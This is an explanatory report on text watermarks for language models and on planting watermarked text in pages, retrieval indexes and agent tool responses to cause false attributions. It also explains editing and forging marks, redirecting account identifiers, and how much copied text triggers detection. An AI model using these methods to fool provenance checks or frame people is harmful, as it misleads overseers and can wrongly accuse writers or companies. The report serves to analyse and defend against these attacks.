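# Planting watermarked text in web pages, retrieval indexes and tool responses to cause false watermark detections

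## What does a text watermark detector measure, and where are such detectors in use?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words, set by a secret key. It uses no hidden characters or odd spacing, and readers cannot see it, but anyone who holds the key can test a passage for it. Several large AI companies now watermark the text their models write, largely because European Union law has required them to mark it since August 2026. The pattern is in the words themselves, so it "will travel with the text when it's copied and pasted elsewhere", as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its support article *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

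That durability also makes false detections possible. Someone could take passages written by a watermarked model and place them on a web page, in a document index or in a software tool's output, where another AI system will read them and may repeat them. The second system's answer could then test positive, although the watermarked model did not write it. How serious this risk is depends on what a detector computes.

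### Tokens, sampling and the key

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may have 250,000 entries. A sampling procedure picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then repeats the process on the longer text. Raschka's recorded lecture *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* gives two examples. After "the capital of Germany is", "Berlin" has nearly all the probability, so sampling picks it practically every time. After a remark that the weather is cold and something, "grey" and "overcast" are about equally likely, so sampling could pick either.

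Watermarking changes the source of that randomness. An ordinary sampler takes its random numbers from a generator whose state nobody keeps. A watermarking sampler computes them from the secret key and the few tokens immediately before the one it is about to choose. Those tokens are called the hash window, which has length h. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. In Raschka's account of Claude's watermark, the window is four words long.

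The numbers look random without the key, but anyone who has it can recompute them for any text and check whether the words follow them more closely than chance would explain. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, an announcement of a new watermark by the French AI company Mistral, compares this to coin tosses. A seeded generator can produce a sequence of heads and tails that looks fair, but anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it. An ordinary coin would match a given run of 12 tosses with probability 2⁻¹², or about 1 in 4,000, so a match of that length is decent evidence that the seed was used.

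Because the window is short, a token in the middle of a copied sentence still has the same tokens before it wherever the sentence is pasted, so the key assigns it the same number and it gets the same score. Only the first h tokens after a cut lose their original window. A detector therefore does not need the original document, the prompt or access to the model.

### Green lists and the z-score

The green list scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) is the easiest to follow. In its basic version h is 1, so before each token, a hash of the previous token seeds a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The sampler then adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws as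 usual. The split changes at every step, so no token is green everywhere.

With δ = 2, a setting the paper uses, the boost multiplies the weight of each green token by e², about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the boost raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88% and lowers the red word's to 12%. If the model instead gives a red word a probability of 99.9% and a green word the remaining 0.1%, the same boost lowers the red word's probability only to about 99.3%.

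To test a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts. If G of the T scored tokens are green, then

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

The z-score is how many standard deviations the number of green tokens is above the number expected by chance. The p-value, calculated from the z-score, is the probability of a score at least that high if the text is unrelated to the key.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example of a watermarked passage of 36 tokens, generated with γ = 0.25, that contains 28 green tokens. The number expected by chance is 0.25 × 36 = 9, with a standard deviation of √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) = √6.75, or about 2.6. The excess of 19 green tokens divided by 2.6 gives a z-score of 7.3. The paper reports 7.4, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. An unmarked passage of 56 tokens has a z-score of 0.31 and a p-value of 0.38, which corresponds to 15 green tokens when 14 are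 expected by chance. A common rule is to report a watermark when z exceeds 4, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000. The 36-token passage needed only 20 green tokens to pass this threshold.

Longer passages give more reliable results. In the same paper, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector found the watermark in 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages at the threshold of 4. Most of the passages it missed had little freedom of wording, typically where the model had reproduced memorized human text.

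### Gumbel-max and tournament sampling

Green lists change the model's probabilities, which can lower the quality of the text. A second family of schemes leaves the probabilities alone and replaces only the source of randomness. The oldest member is Gumbel-max sampling, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta that builds on the method, describes the steps. The key and the hash window assign every candidate token a number R between 0 and 1. The sampler raises R to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for the token, and picks the token with the largest result.

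Suppose "grey" and "overcast" again each have probability 0.5, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.9 and 0.6. Raising these to the power 1/0.5 squares them, giving 0.81 and 0.36, so "grey" is chosen. In another context, the key would produce different numbers and "overcast" might be chosen. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it, so researchers call the scheme distortion-free.

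The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). "Grey" contributes −ln(0.1) = 2.3. In text unrelated to the key, R is as likely to be low as high, and the average contribution is 1, so the expected sum over T tokens is T. The sum then follows a gamma distribution, which gives an exact p-value. Sander and colleagues show that for marked text, the expected sum exceeds T by at least 0.64 times the text's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities.

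Predictable text has little entropy, which weakens the watermark. Suppose "Berlin" has probability 0.99 and an R of 0.3, while "Hamburg" has probability 0.01 and an R of 0.9. Raising each R to the power of one divided by the word's probability gives 0.296 for "Berlin" and 0.00003 for "Hamburg". "Berlin" is therefore chosen despite its lower R, and it adds only 0.36 to the score, less than the per-token average for unmarked text.

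A practical drawback of Gumbel-max is that, with a single key, the same prompt always produces the same answer. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by choosing each token through a knockout tournament. The sampler first draws candidates at random from the model's ordinary distribution, and the same token may appear more than once. The key and the hash window give each distinct token a string of zeros and ones, one digit per round. In the first round, the sampler pairs the candidates and keeps the one in each pair with the higher first digit, breaking ties at random. The second round uses the second digit, and so on until one candidate is left.

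Say there are three rounds and eight candidates: four times "grey", three times "overcast" and once "bleak". The digits are 1-0-1 for "grey", 0-1-1 for "overcast" and 1-1-0 for "bleak". The draw pairs grey with overcast, grey with grey, overcast with bleak, and overcast with grey. "Overcast" has a zero in first place and loses all three of its matches, which leaves three greys and the one "bleak". In the second round one grey beats another on a coin toss, while "bleak" beats the third grey by 1 to 0. In the final the third digits count, and "grey" wins. Two of its three digits are ones, and that is the mark: over many tokens, winners carry more ones than the half that chance would give, and a detector can simply average the digits. (Working implementations use more rounds and calculate the outcome directly instead of staging the matches.)

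If all eight candidates are the same word, every match compares that word with itself, and its digits are whatever the key assigned. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. It adds that proofreading leaves a watermark only in the few corrections, and that code generally carries less of it than prose. By the same logic, a passage of prose that could be worded many ways holds far more signal per token than a table of facts, no matter who copies it.

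OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, dates from October 2026 and falls between the green list and Gumbel-max. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, explain that it sorts the vocabulary into blocks, lets the key influence the choice of block up to a fixed "entropy budget", and leaves the rest to chance. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report, gave a simplified example to a Chinese science newspaper, in 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In it, the model is evenly split between "warm" and "cold". Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the split stays even when averaged over all keys, but any one key leaves a bias that its holder can look for. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, for long texts with predictable wording, detecting the basic version of textGrain requires more of the marked text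 to survive editing than detecting Gumbel-max does.

### What the p-value assumes

Every p-value is calculated under a null hypothesis, and its exact wording matters here. The hypothesis is that the text was produced independently of the key. In Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's formal version, each token's score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, given everything that came before it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that the text "is generated with no knowledge of the red list rule", while Sander and colleagues use the shorter "text not watermarked".

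For most texts these formulations are equivalent, but they differ when someone copies watermarked text. A student might find a watermarked paragraph on a website and type it into her essay. She knows nothing about any red list, and no watermarked model wrote the essay. But a sampler used the key to choose the words of that paragraph, so they score as high in her essay as they did on the website. Because the text is not independent of the key, the null hypothesis is false, and a detector that rejects it has made no statistical error.

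The false-positive rate therefore offers little protection here. Three in 100,000 is the rate at which texts unrelated to the key score above the threshold by accident. It does not limit how often people or machines reuse marked words. In the student's case, the mistake comes after detection, if a teacher takes the positive result as proof that a model wrote the essay. This is a false attribution, in which someone takes a positive result to show that some model, person or company produced a text when the marked words came from elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 makes accidental positives extremely rare, but a copied paragraph that scores 7 still tests positive.

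Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee treat an edited text as a mixture in which some positions still depend on the watermark key and the rest do not. They use the same mixture for paraphrased text and for watermarked text combined with human writing. A Claude answer that an editor has half rewritten can therefore produce the same total as a human article with a Claude passage pasted into it. The calculation also treats the scored positions as separate pieces of evidence, which fails if a text repeats itself, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated sequence only once.

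### Retrieved documents and tool responses

The student copied by hand, but AI systems now routinely take in other people's text, much of it in two ways.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering a question using documents that the system looks up first. An operator collects the documents, which may be a company's manuals or a large part of the web, splits them into passages and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, a search program ranks the passages by how well they match it and copies the best few into the model's context, the text the model takes as input. The model then writes an answer, often following the passages' wording and sometimes quoting them. Its weights do not change. Whoever wrote the retrieved passages has therefore supplied part of the text the answer is based on, without any access to the model or its operator. Sander and colleagues mention RAG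 systems as one place where the owner of a watermarked model might want to trace its output.

Tool calls let the model choose more of what enters its context. A model working as an agent, meaning that it works through a task over many steps, can write a structured request such as a search query, a web address to open or a command for another program. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result, called the tool response, to the context. The model reads it and may make another request, and a long task can involve hundreds of these exchanges. A tool response can be a single number, a whole web page, or a report that a different language model has written and watermarked. If the agent copies a few sentences from such a report into its final answer, those sentences keep nearly the same watermark scores, and a detector that receives only the answer has no record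 of where they came from.

### Who marks text, and who can test for it

Until 2026 Google was the main company known to watermark text in a large product. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google uses SynthID in the production systems of Gemini, its family of models, and has released the text version as open-source code. Anyone can use this code to watermark their own model's output with their own key. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains that the release's detector is a classifier that the user trains on watermarked and unmarked samples, and that models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) can share one watermark. A positive result from such a detector therefore points to a key and its settings, which more than one model may use. Outsiders cannot use the released code to test for Gemini's own watermark, because that requires Google's key.

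The EU AI Act's duty to mark text took effect on 2 August 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives 2 December as the deadline for older models. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. By early December, its list of supported models had nineteen entries, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, the newest. The mark may be unreliable for six of the older models when a developer changes the sampling settings. Text from current models also carries the mark when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Claude is therefore a plentiful source of marked text for anyone with an account.

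Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview. It is open on application to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as to selected companies that must check their own Claude output. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that most people still could not test a text on 20 November. This restriction makes it hard for someone who plants marked text to confirm that it works, and for someone whose writing tests positive to repeat the test.

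OpenAI followed on 5 October with a narrower plan, described in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, the company's coding agent, was to carry the textGrain mark in the EU within weeks. Developers anywhere can switch it on for selected models, but it is off by default. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, which reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls watermarking and detection of text "early technologies with significant limitations", and its figures support this. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, far looser than the three in 100,000 of the green-list example, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates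 were substantially lower for mathematics. In a test on 400-token texts included in Li's interview, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Detection would presumably fall in much the same way for a planted passage that a model paraphrases before repeating.

Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the EU's code of practice on marking, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Meta has also published the code for TextSeal, but this is not evidence that its products use it. Mistral, the latest provider to announce a watermark, reported on 2 December that it could detect 91 to 95% of marked 256-token outputs at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its watermark, Keyrings, is a form of Gumbel-max that picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, so the same prompt no longer always yields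 the same answer.

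## What is the attack, and how does it differ from forging a watermark?

In this attack, called a replay, someone copies text that a watermarked model wrote and reuses it in a new place, without knowing the key. A planted passage is text that someone puts in a web page, retrieval index or tool response in this way to cause false detections. Forging means producing new text that passes the detector without the key, usually after learning the watermark's pattern from many samples. Most published experiments on false detections involve forging or editing marked text, although copying is easier than either and keeps the watermark at full strength.

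### Three conclusions from one positive result

Suppose a journalist writing about an old bridge asks a search assistant for the bridge's history. The assistant's model doesn't watermark its output. The assistant fetches a local-history page where someone has planted several watermarked paragraphs written by Claude, and it repeats them almost word for word in its answer. The journalist pastes the answer into her article and credits the assistant. Her editor, who has access to Anthropic's detector, runs the article through it and gets a positive result.

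The editor would be right to conclude that the article contains words chosen with Anthropic's key. He would be wrong to conclude that Claude wrote the assistant's answer, because another model wrote it, although Claude had produced the same sentences earlier for someone else. He would also be wrong to conclude that the journalist, or the company behind the assistant, used Claude, since neither has ever sent Claude a request.

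The detector calculates its score from the words alone. To know who used which model, the editor would need records of requests, which the score doesn't contain. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's core assumption as "that a specific watermark proves authorship by a specific model", and refutes it by forging a watermark. Replaying genuine watermarked text also refutes it, and requires no technical work.

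Multi-bit watermarks do hold a little information about the request. They hide a short message in the text, typically the identifier of the account that asked for it, and a decoder with the key can read the message. Decoding replayed text would identify the account that first generated it, so a planter has a good reason not to use his own. If he copied paragraphs that a stranger had generated and published, the decoder would return the stranger's identifier, even though the stranger had nothing to do with the article.

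### Why replay breaks no cryptography

A watermark's secret key determines which tokens score well after a given hash window. Someone who copies a watermarked passage doesn't need to work these out, because the model has already chosen the tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example passage of 36 tokens, 28 of them green. If a student pastes it into an essay, only the first token follows a different token than before, and the scheme's hash window is one token long, so the other 35 keep their colours. At least 27 tokens are still green, and the passage on its own still has a z-score of 6.9 or more. The detector is right to reject its null hypothesis because the words still depend on the key, and any mistake lies in what people conclude from the result.

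Replay is a known attack on network protocols. An eavesdropper who records an encrypted command to open a garage door can send it again later without decrypting it. The usual defense is to put a counter or the time in every command, so the receiver can refuse an old one. An ordinary text watermark contains no date or addressee. Its designers also want it to survive copying, because people who pass off AI text as their own usually copy it.

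Much of the research defines spoofing in a way that excludes replay. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on watermarks, defines spoofing as generating text that a detector accepts although the genuine watermarking process did not produce it. A planted passage doesn't fit this definition because the genuine process did produce it. Success rates for spoofing in this sense therefore don't measure replay, and a defence that lowers them may do nothing against replay.

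### Who plants, what they need and who suffers

Anyone who can write to a place that the target system reads can be the planter. They might own a web page, post comments on someone else's, contribute files to a shared index or run a service that agents call as a tool. They also need marked text, which they can request from a watermarked model or copy from someone who has already done so. They don't need the key, the detector, the name of the watermarking scheme or access to the model that will read their text. If they can't test the passage first, they can make it longer and choose a subject that can be worded in many ways.

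The attacker has little control over the rest. The target system may never fetch the page, or it may fetch it and rewrite everything. A replay can also happen without bad intent. If a company fills its help pages with Claude's prose, every system that reads those pages is reading watermarked text, and an answer that quotes them can test positive in the same way.

Who is harmed depends on which text someone tests. If it is the final answer, or a document that includes it, the likely victim is a writer such as the journalist. If her newspaper allows search assistants but forbids drafting with Claude, the positive result looks like proof that she broke the rule. If the newspaper forbids AI altogether, she did break the rule, and the result is misleading only about which model she used. The accusation is most clearly false when the writer used no AI and quoted the planted page by hand.

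A search engine or a company collecting training data might instead test the fetched page and drop whatever tests positive. Someone could then paste watermarked paragraphs into the comments under a competitor's article, hoping the filter removes the whole page. The watermarked model did write those paragraphs, and the mistake is to attribute the rest of the page to it as well. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) lists four uses in which false provenance is particularly consequential: filtering, model attribution, ownership claims and compliance decisions.

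Planted text can also end up in a training corpus. If a company trains a model on pages full of a rival's watermarked text and the model then shows traces of the watermark, the rival may accuse the company of copying its model. Such an accusation could threaten an entire product, which is more serious than a filter removing one of the victim's pages.

The detector operator is a possible victim in every case. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, write that spoofing at scale "nullifies the value of the watermark", and the same holds for replay. A critic would not need many examples, since every accused student could cite a single court ruling that quotes a planted passage and tests positive. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, conclude that robust watermarks (marks that survive editing) are unsuitable as the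 sole proof of authenticity.

The attack can cause a false detection only if the final text is written by a person, an unmarked model or a model with a different company's mark. If Claude reads a page of planted Claude text and answers a question about it, the answer carries Anthropic's mark anyway, so a positive test correctly identifies Claude as the writer. If a model with another company's mark writes the answer, the text could test positive with both companies' detectors. Anyone who saw both results would have reason to suspect copying, but so far each company tests only for its own mark. The attack also achieves nothing if nobody tests the text, or if the publisher openly says that the model in question writes its articles.

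### Editing marked text

To make trouble for a writer, the planted words can be perfectly bland. To embarrass the model's owner, an attacker needs marked text that is false or offensive, and the model may refuse to write it. Pang and colleagues showed that he can get it by changing a few words of an ordinary answer, a method they call piggyback spoofing. They imagine someone posting fake news on social media and blaming a company's model for it, or slipping malicious code with the company's mark into public software. (The second would be harder, given how weak the mark in code usually is.)

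The method works because changing one token can alter only that token's score and the scores of the next h tokens, whose hash windows include it. With the four-word window that Raschka gives for Claude, one change affects roughly five scores in a text that may have hundreds. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that ends by calling someone "good". An attacker who changes this last word to "bad" reverses the meaning but affects only one score.

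They also show a longer example, a watermarked tribute to a Canadian award winner in which 95% of the tokens were green. The edited version calls her a troublemaker, "notorious for her questionable character", and 85% of its tokens are still green.

Pang and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They had Llama-2-7B write watermarked answers to prompts from a set of 500, then asked GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in each answer to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning. Of the edited texts, 94.17% kept a z-score above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and found that 92 were fluent and had become wrong or reversed. After the edit, one text stated that people had been using computers for 700 years and that ENIAC was slower than any other calculator of its time. Its z-score had fallen from 4.93 to 4.36.

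In a cruder test, they inserted toxic words at random positions until the detector no longer found the watermark. Across the three schemes they tried, the median text could be lengthened by more than 20% with the mark still detected, which is over 40 extra words in a 200-word text. OpenAI's moderation model had rated the original texts as violations with a confidence of about 0.01, and it rated the altered ones at a median of more than 0.8. More words could be inserted when the watermark was more robust, so a provider that makes its mark harder for students to remove also makes this attack easier.

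It is debatable whether all of this counts as spoofing. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) points out that nobody has drawn a clear line between a spoofed text and a marked text that someone has edited. For example, an editor who corrects a date in a Claude answer makes the same kind of change as an attacker who falsifies one. The paper adds that editing marked text can produce only a limited range of texts, because the original model still has to write most of the words. Some newer designs, such as the one in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026), combine a robust mark with a fragile one that editing destroys. If a planter leaves the text unedited, there are no falsified words for such a design to detect.

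### Learning to forge

An attacker who forges a watermark does not have to reuse the original model's words. He writes what he likes, usually with his own small model, and steers the wording towards tokens that the key favours. He first has to discover which tokens these are, and the published methods differ mainly in how they do this.

Jovanović and colleagues built the first automated attack of this kind that worked in realistic conditions. They assumed an attacker who knows the type of watermark and its settings but has neither the key nor access to the detector. The attacker sends the watermarked model 30,000 requests, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. He then counts how often each token follows each short group of preceding tokens and compares the counts with those from an unmarked model. If a token follows a group much more often in the marked text, it is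 probably green after that group. Finally, the attacker's own model writes new text, with a bonus for every token that looks green. The main target was a green-list variant with a three-token window, which researchers had previously considered safe from spoofing.

Pang and colleagues tried the same attack against a model that rotates among several keys. With one key, 91% of the forgeries succeeded. With three keys, 13% did, and with more than seven, almost none did. Mistral's Keyrings watermark, which has several hidden sets of keys, should benefit similarly. Rotation doesn't protect against a planted passage, because the passage still matches whichever key produced it.

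DITTO, from 2025, needs no knowledge of the watermarking scheme. It relies on radioactivity, the trace that watermarked text leaves in a model trained on it. An and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 10,000 outputs of the watermarked model and compared its token scores before and after training. The difference, averaged over many contexts, consists largely of the watermark's influence. They computed one average for all contexts and one for each short sequence of preceding tokens, then added a weighted sum of these averages to the untrained model's scores as it generated text. Training alone gave weaker results in nearly all their tests.

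*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs far fewer samples. The attacker collects 100 pairs of an unmarked text and the watermarked model's paraphrase of it, then trains a paraphrasing model of their own by reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts instead of supplying correct answers. The model is rewarded for each token that is more probable given the marked paraphrase than given the original, and the reward is larger where the choice of words is freer. It is also rewarded for keeping the meaning of the original. Training a four-billion-parameter model took about an hour and a half on four professional graphics cards.

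In MarkSec, Li and colleagues tested De-Mark, an older method that sends specially built prompts to the watermarked model and observes which candidate tokens the watermark favours. They classify it as needing live access and information about token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returned to counting tokens, but let the attacker switch at each step among several guesses about which preceding tokens matter.

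| Source of marked text | What the attacker needs | How often it tests positive |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy | One marked text | As the original does, if copied whole |
| Piggyback edits (Pang and colleagues) | One request and a few edits | 94% above z = 4 |
| Token counts (Jovanović and colleagues) | 30,000 requests; knowledge of the scheme | Over 80% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, counting only texts of good quality |
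| Imitation by training (An and colleagues) | 10,000 marked texts | At a nominal 1%: 70–99% for green lists; for SynthID-Text, 84–89% in creative writing and 6–13% in book reports |
| Reinforcement learning (Huang and colleagues) | 100 pairs of texts | 52–62% on five schemes and 36% on a sixth, counting only texts that kept their meaning |
| De-Mark (Li and colleagues) | About 20,000 token queries | 98–100% at a target of 1%; 47–64% counting only texts that passed a quality check |
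| Switching among guesses (Zhang and colleagues) | 10,000 marked texts | 36–48% for green lists at 1% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the methods because they come from different models, thresholds and definitions of success. Later tests of the token-counting attack also found much lower success rates than the early result of more than 80%. When An and colleagues ran it for comparison, between 10% and 42% of its texts passed at the nominal 1% setting. Zhang and colleagues, who gave it only 10,000 samples, measured 6–19%. In MarkSec it succeeded with at most 1% of texts. Differences in models and settings may explain much of the drop, but someone who cannot see the detector cannot rely on an attack that is so sensitive to them.

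DITTO's figures need a similar correction. In the column for a 1% false-positive rate, 6–15% of unmarked texts from the same small Llama models tested positive, so the threshold was looser than its label. For SynthID-Text book reports, the forgeries tested positive about as often as unmarked text. When the attacking and watermarked models came from different families, the success rate was 43–55%. Huang and colleagues also ran DITTO with their four-billion-parameter model against a green-list variant. The detector found a watermark in 94% of the results, but only 56% both tested positive and kept the meaning of the text they were supposed to paraphrase.

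Their own method is erratic too. Against one distortion-free scheme, doubling the number of training pairs from 100 to 200 reduced its success rate from 61% to 25%. Its six targets did not include SynthID-Text or OpenAI's textGrain, so we can infer little from the result about the watermarks in Claude's or ChatGPT's text.

In Li and colleagues' runs of De-Mark, the detector accepted nearly all of the forgeries but only 56–80% of the genuine watermarked texts. A forger can favour green tokens more strongly than the provider would risk, but this makes the prose worse. Between a third and a half of the accepted forgeries failed the quality check. Each run of 100 texts also took more than eleven hours of computing.

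The evidence that forgery works against SynthID-Text, the type of watermark on Claude's output, is thin and mixed. DITTO did well on creative writing but failed on book reports. Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their settings, where genuine marked text averaged a score of 0.584, forged text averaged 0.505, and chance would give about 0.5. Asking the model to write a passage produces a far stronger mark than forging the mark does.

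A public detector would make forging much easier. Pang and colleagues had a local model propose three likely tokens at each step and kept the one that raised the detector's score most. With about three queries per token, 98% of the texts passed a green-list detector. Adding a little noise to the reported score reduced this pass rate to zero and lowered the detector's accuracy by one percentage point. A secret key fixed the noise for each text so that nobody could average it away. The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI place on access to their detectors therefore also hinder forgers.

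### What forging adds to replay

Forging a watermark mainly gives the attacker more control over the content. In one of Jovanović and colleagues' experiments, the watermarked Llama model refused every harmful request in the test set. The attacker learned its watermark from harmless answers and used a more compliant model, which refused only 4% of the requests, to write the harmful ones. Of these harmful answers, 87% were of good quality and tested positive. Replay could not have supplied such texts, and piggyback editing could have done so only within the limits of the original wording. This control is worth the effort for someone who wants to ruin a company's reputation, but it adds little for someone who wants a journalist's article to test positive, because the watermarked model will already write about ordinary subjects such as the history of a bridge.

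Forging a watermark also leaves more evidence than planting watermarked text. A forger only partly knows how the key affects word choice, and researchers have built statistical tests for the irregularities that result. An unedited planted passage lacks these irregularities because the real sampler generated every word.

A forger can choose whom to incriminate if the watermark carries account identifiers. In *Pin It on Anyone*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) rewrite a marked text so that the provider's decoder extracts a different user's identifier from it. In the scheme they explain most fully, the key links each context to one bit of the identifier and splits the vocabulary into two halves. The bit's value determines which half the sampler favours.

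An attacker with several accounts compares their token probabilities with those of the unmarked base model to see which half each account favours. Accounts favour the same half if their digits match and opposite halves if they differ. The attacker must also know the identifiers, which he uses with this pattern to work out which half the victim's account would favour. A paraphrasing model then rewrites the text with words from that half wherever it can.

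Batorski and colleagues tested five watermarking methods on four models. With enough accounts, the attack redirected the identifier in almost all cases, although some schemes resisted it. If the attacker has too few accounts, or their identifiers are too similar, he can't tell several possible victims apart and has to guess. He needs the base model's probabilities, but not the key or the decoder. Anyone can compute these probabilities if the model's weights are public, but attacking a closed model requires an insider.

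## How much copied text makes a whole document test positive?

A planted passage rarely makes up all of the tested text. In the example of the old bridge, the search assistant might copy three sentences from the planted page and write the rest of its answer itself, and the journalist might paste that answer into a much longer article. The unmarked words dilute the watermark, but they don't cancel it. For a green-list watermark, a short formula gives the number of copied tokens needed for a positive result.

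### The dilution formula

Suppose a detector scores N tokens, and m of them come from a planted passage. A fraction g of the copied tokens is green. Among the other tokens the fraction is γ, as in any unmarked text. The expected number of green tokens is then

mg + (N − m)γ = Nγ + m(g − γ).

The detector subtracts Nγ, the number expected by chance, and divides by the standard deviation:

z = m(g − γ) / √(Nγ(1 − γ)).

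Unmarked tokens add noise that grows with the square root of the document's length, N, but on average they add nothing to the numerator of this fraction. The number of copied tokens needed to reach a given z therefore grows with √N, so a document four times as long needs only twice as many copied tokens.

If γ = 0.25, the threshold is z = 4 and 60% of the copied tokens are green, a document of N tokens needs about 4.95√N copied tokens to test positive.

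| Tokens tested | Copied tokens needed | Share of the text | z of the copied tokens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 99 | 25% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 157 | 16% | 10 |
| 2,000 | 222 | 11% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 495 | 5% | 18 |

Ninety-nine tokens are roughly 75 English words, or three or four sentences. With these amounts of copied text, the expected score equals the threshold, so about half of the documents would test positive. A 1,000-token document would need about 220 copied tokens to have a 95% chance of testing positive.

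The share of green tokens in the copied passage matters as much as its length. In the 36-token example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 78% of the tokens were green. At that share, 104 copied tokens would be enough to make a 1,000-token document test positive. At 40% green, it would take 365. A lower detection threshold also reduces the number needed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the rate at which OpenAI reports its results, z needs to be only 2.33, and 58 copied tokens would be enough for a 400-token answer.

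Other schemes follow the same square-root law with different constants. In Gumbel-max, an unmarked token's score has an average and a variance of 1, so z is roughly m(μ − 1)/√N, where μ is the average score of a marked token. Sander and colleagues use μ = 1.2 in one example. At that strength, a 400-token answer reaches z = 4 only when every token is marked, and a 1,000-token document needs 632 marked tokens. The 60% in the table therefore corresponds to a fairly strong mark.

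The first h tokens of each copied span don't count towards m, because their hash windows have changed. The hash windows of the h tokens after the span include copied words, but this doesn't reduce m because those tokens never carried a mark. With the four-word window that Raschka gives for Claude, a 1,000-token document would need 161 copied tokens in one piece, or 197 in ten pieces, to test positive. If the model broke the passage into runs of five tokens, only one token in five would count, and the document would need 785.

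The score doesn't show how much of the text was marked. A 1,000-token document written entirely by a weakly watermarked model, with 30.5% of its tokens green, would score the same as a document with 157 copied tokens. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that for green-list schemes, nobody can work out the marked share from the token scores without also knowing the model's word probabilities. For schemes with graded scores, such as Gumbel-max, the paper gives estimators that work under mild conditions.

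### The copy-paste experiments

Researchers first measured dilution to find out whether people could hide watermarked text in a longer document. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) inserted passages from a watermarked Llama model into human-written text, varying the share of the text that was watermarked and the number of passages it was split into. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked document scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and undiluted watermarked text gave more than 0.999.

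When a quarter of the text was marked, the paper reports an AUC below 0.7 for 200-token documents and below 0.85 for 600-token ones. However, its introduction gives an AUC above 0.95 for the same proportion, 150 marked tokens in a 600-token passage. The formula supports the higher figure. Even if only half of the marked tokens were green, the expected z would be 3.5, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99. The lower figures are close to what the formula predicts when only 10% of the text is marked, another setting in the study.

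Later experiments cover the schemes that companies now use, or close relatives of them. *MirrorMark* (2026) reports copy-paste tests on 400-token texts, each carrying a hidden 36-bit message. With half of each text replaced and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector identified every text with a Gumbel-max watermark. For tournament watermarks, the family that includes SynthID-Text, it identified 76% or 79% of the texts, depending on how it combined the scores. With 30% replaced, those figures rose to 97% or 98%. So 200 marked tokens in a 400-token text were not always enough, even at a lenient threshold. A watermark that doesn't have to carry a message would probably be detected more often.

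Watermarks are also getting stronger. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version of Meta's watermark raises the share of 100-token answers detected by 8 to 22 percentage points over TextSeal, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and equal diversity of output. If the gain comes from a stronger signal in each token, a planter needs less copied text to make a document test positive.

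### Detectors that search for the best window

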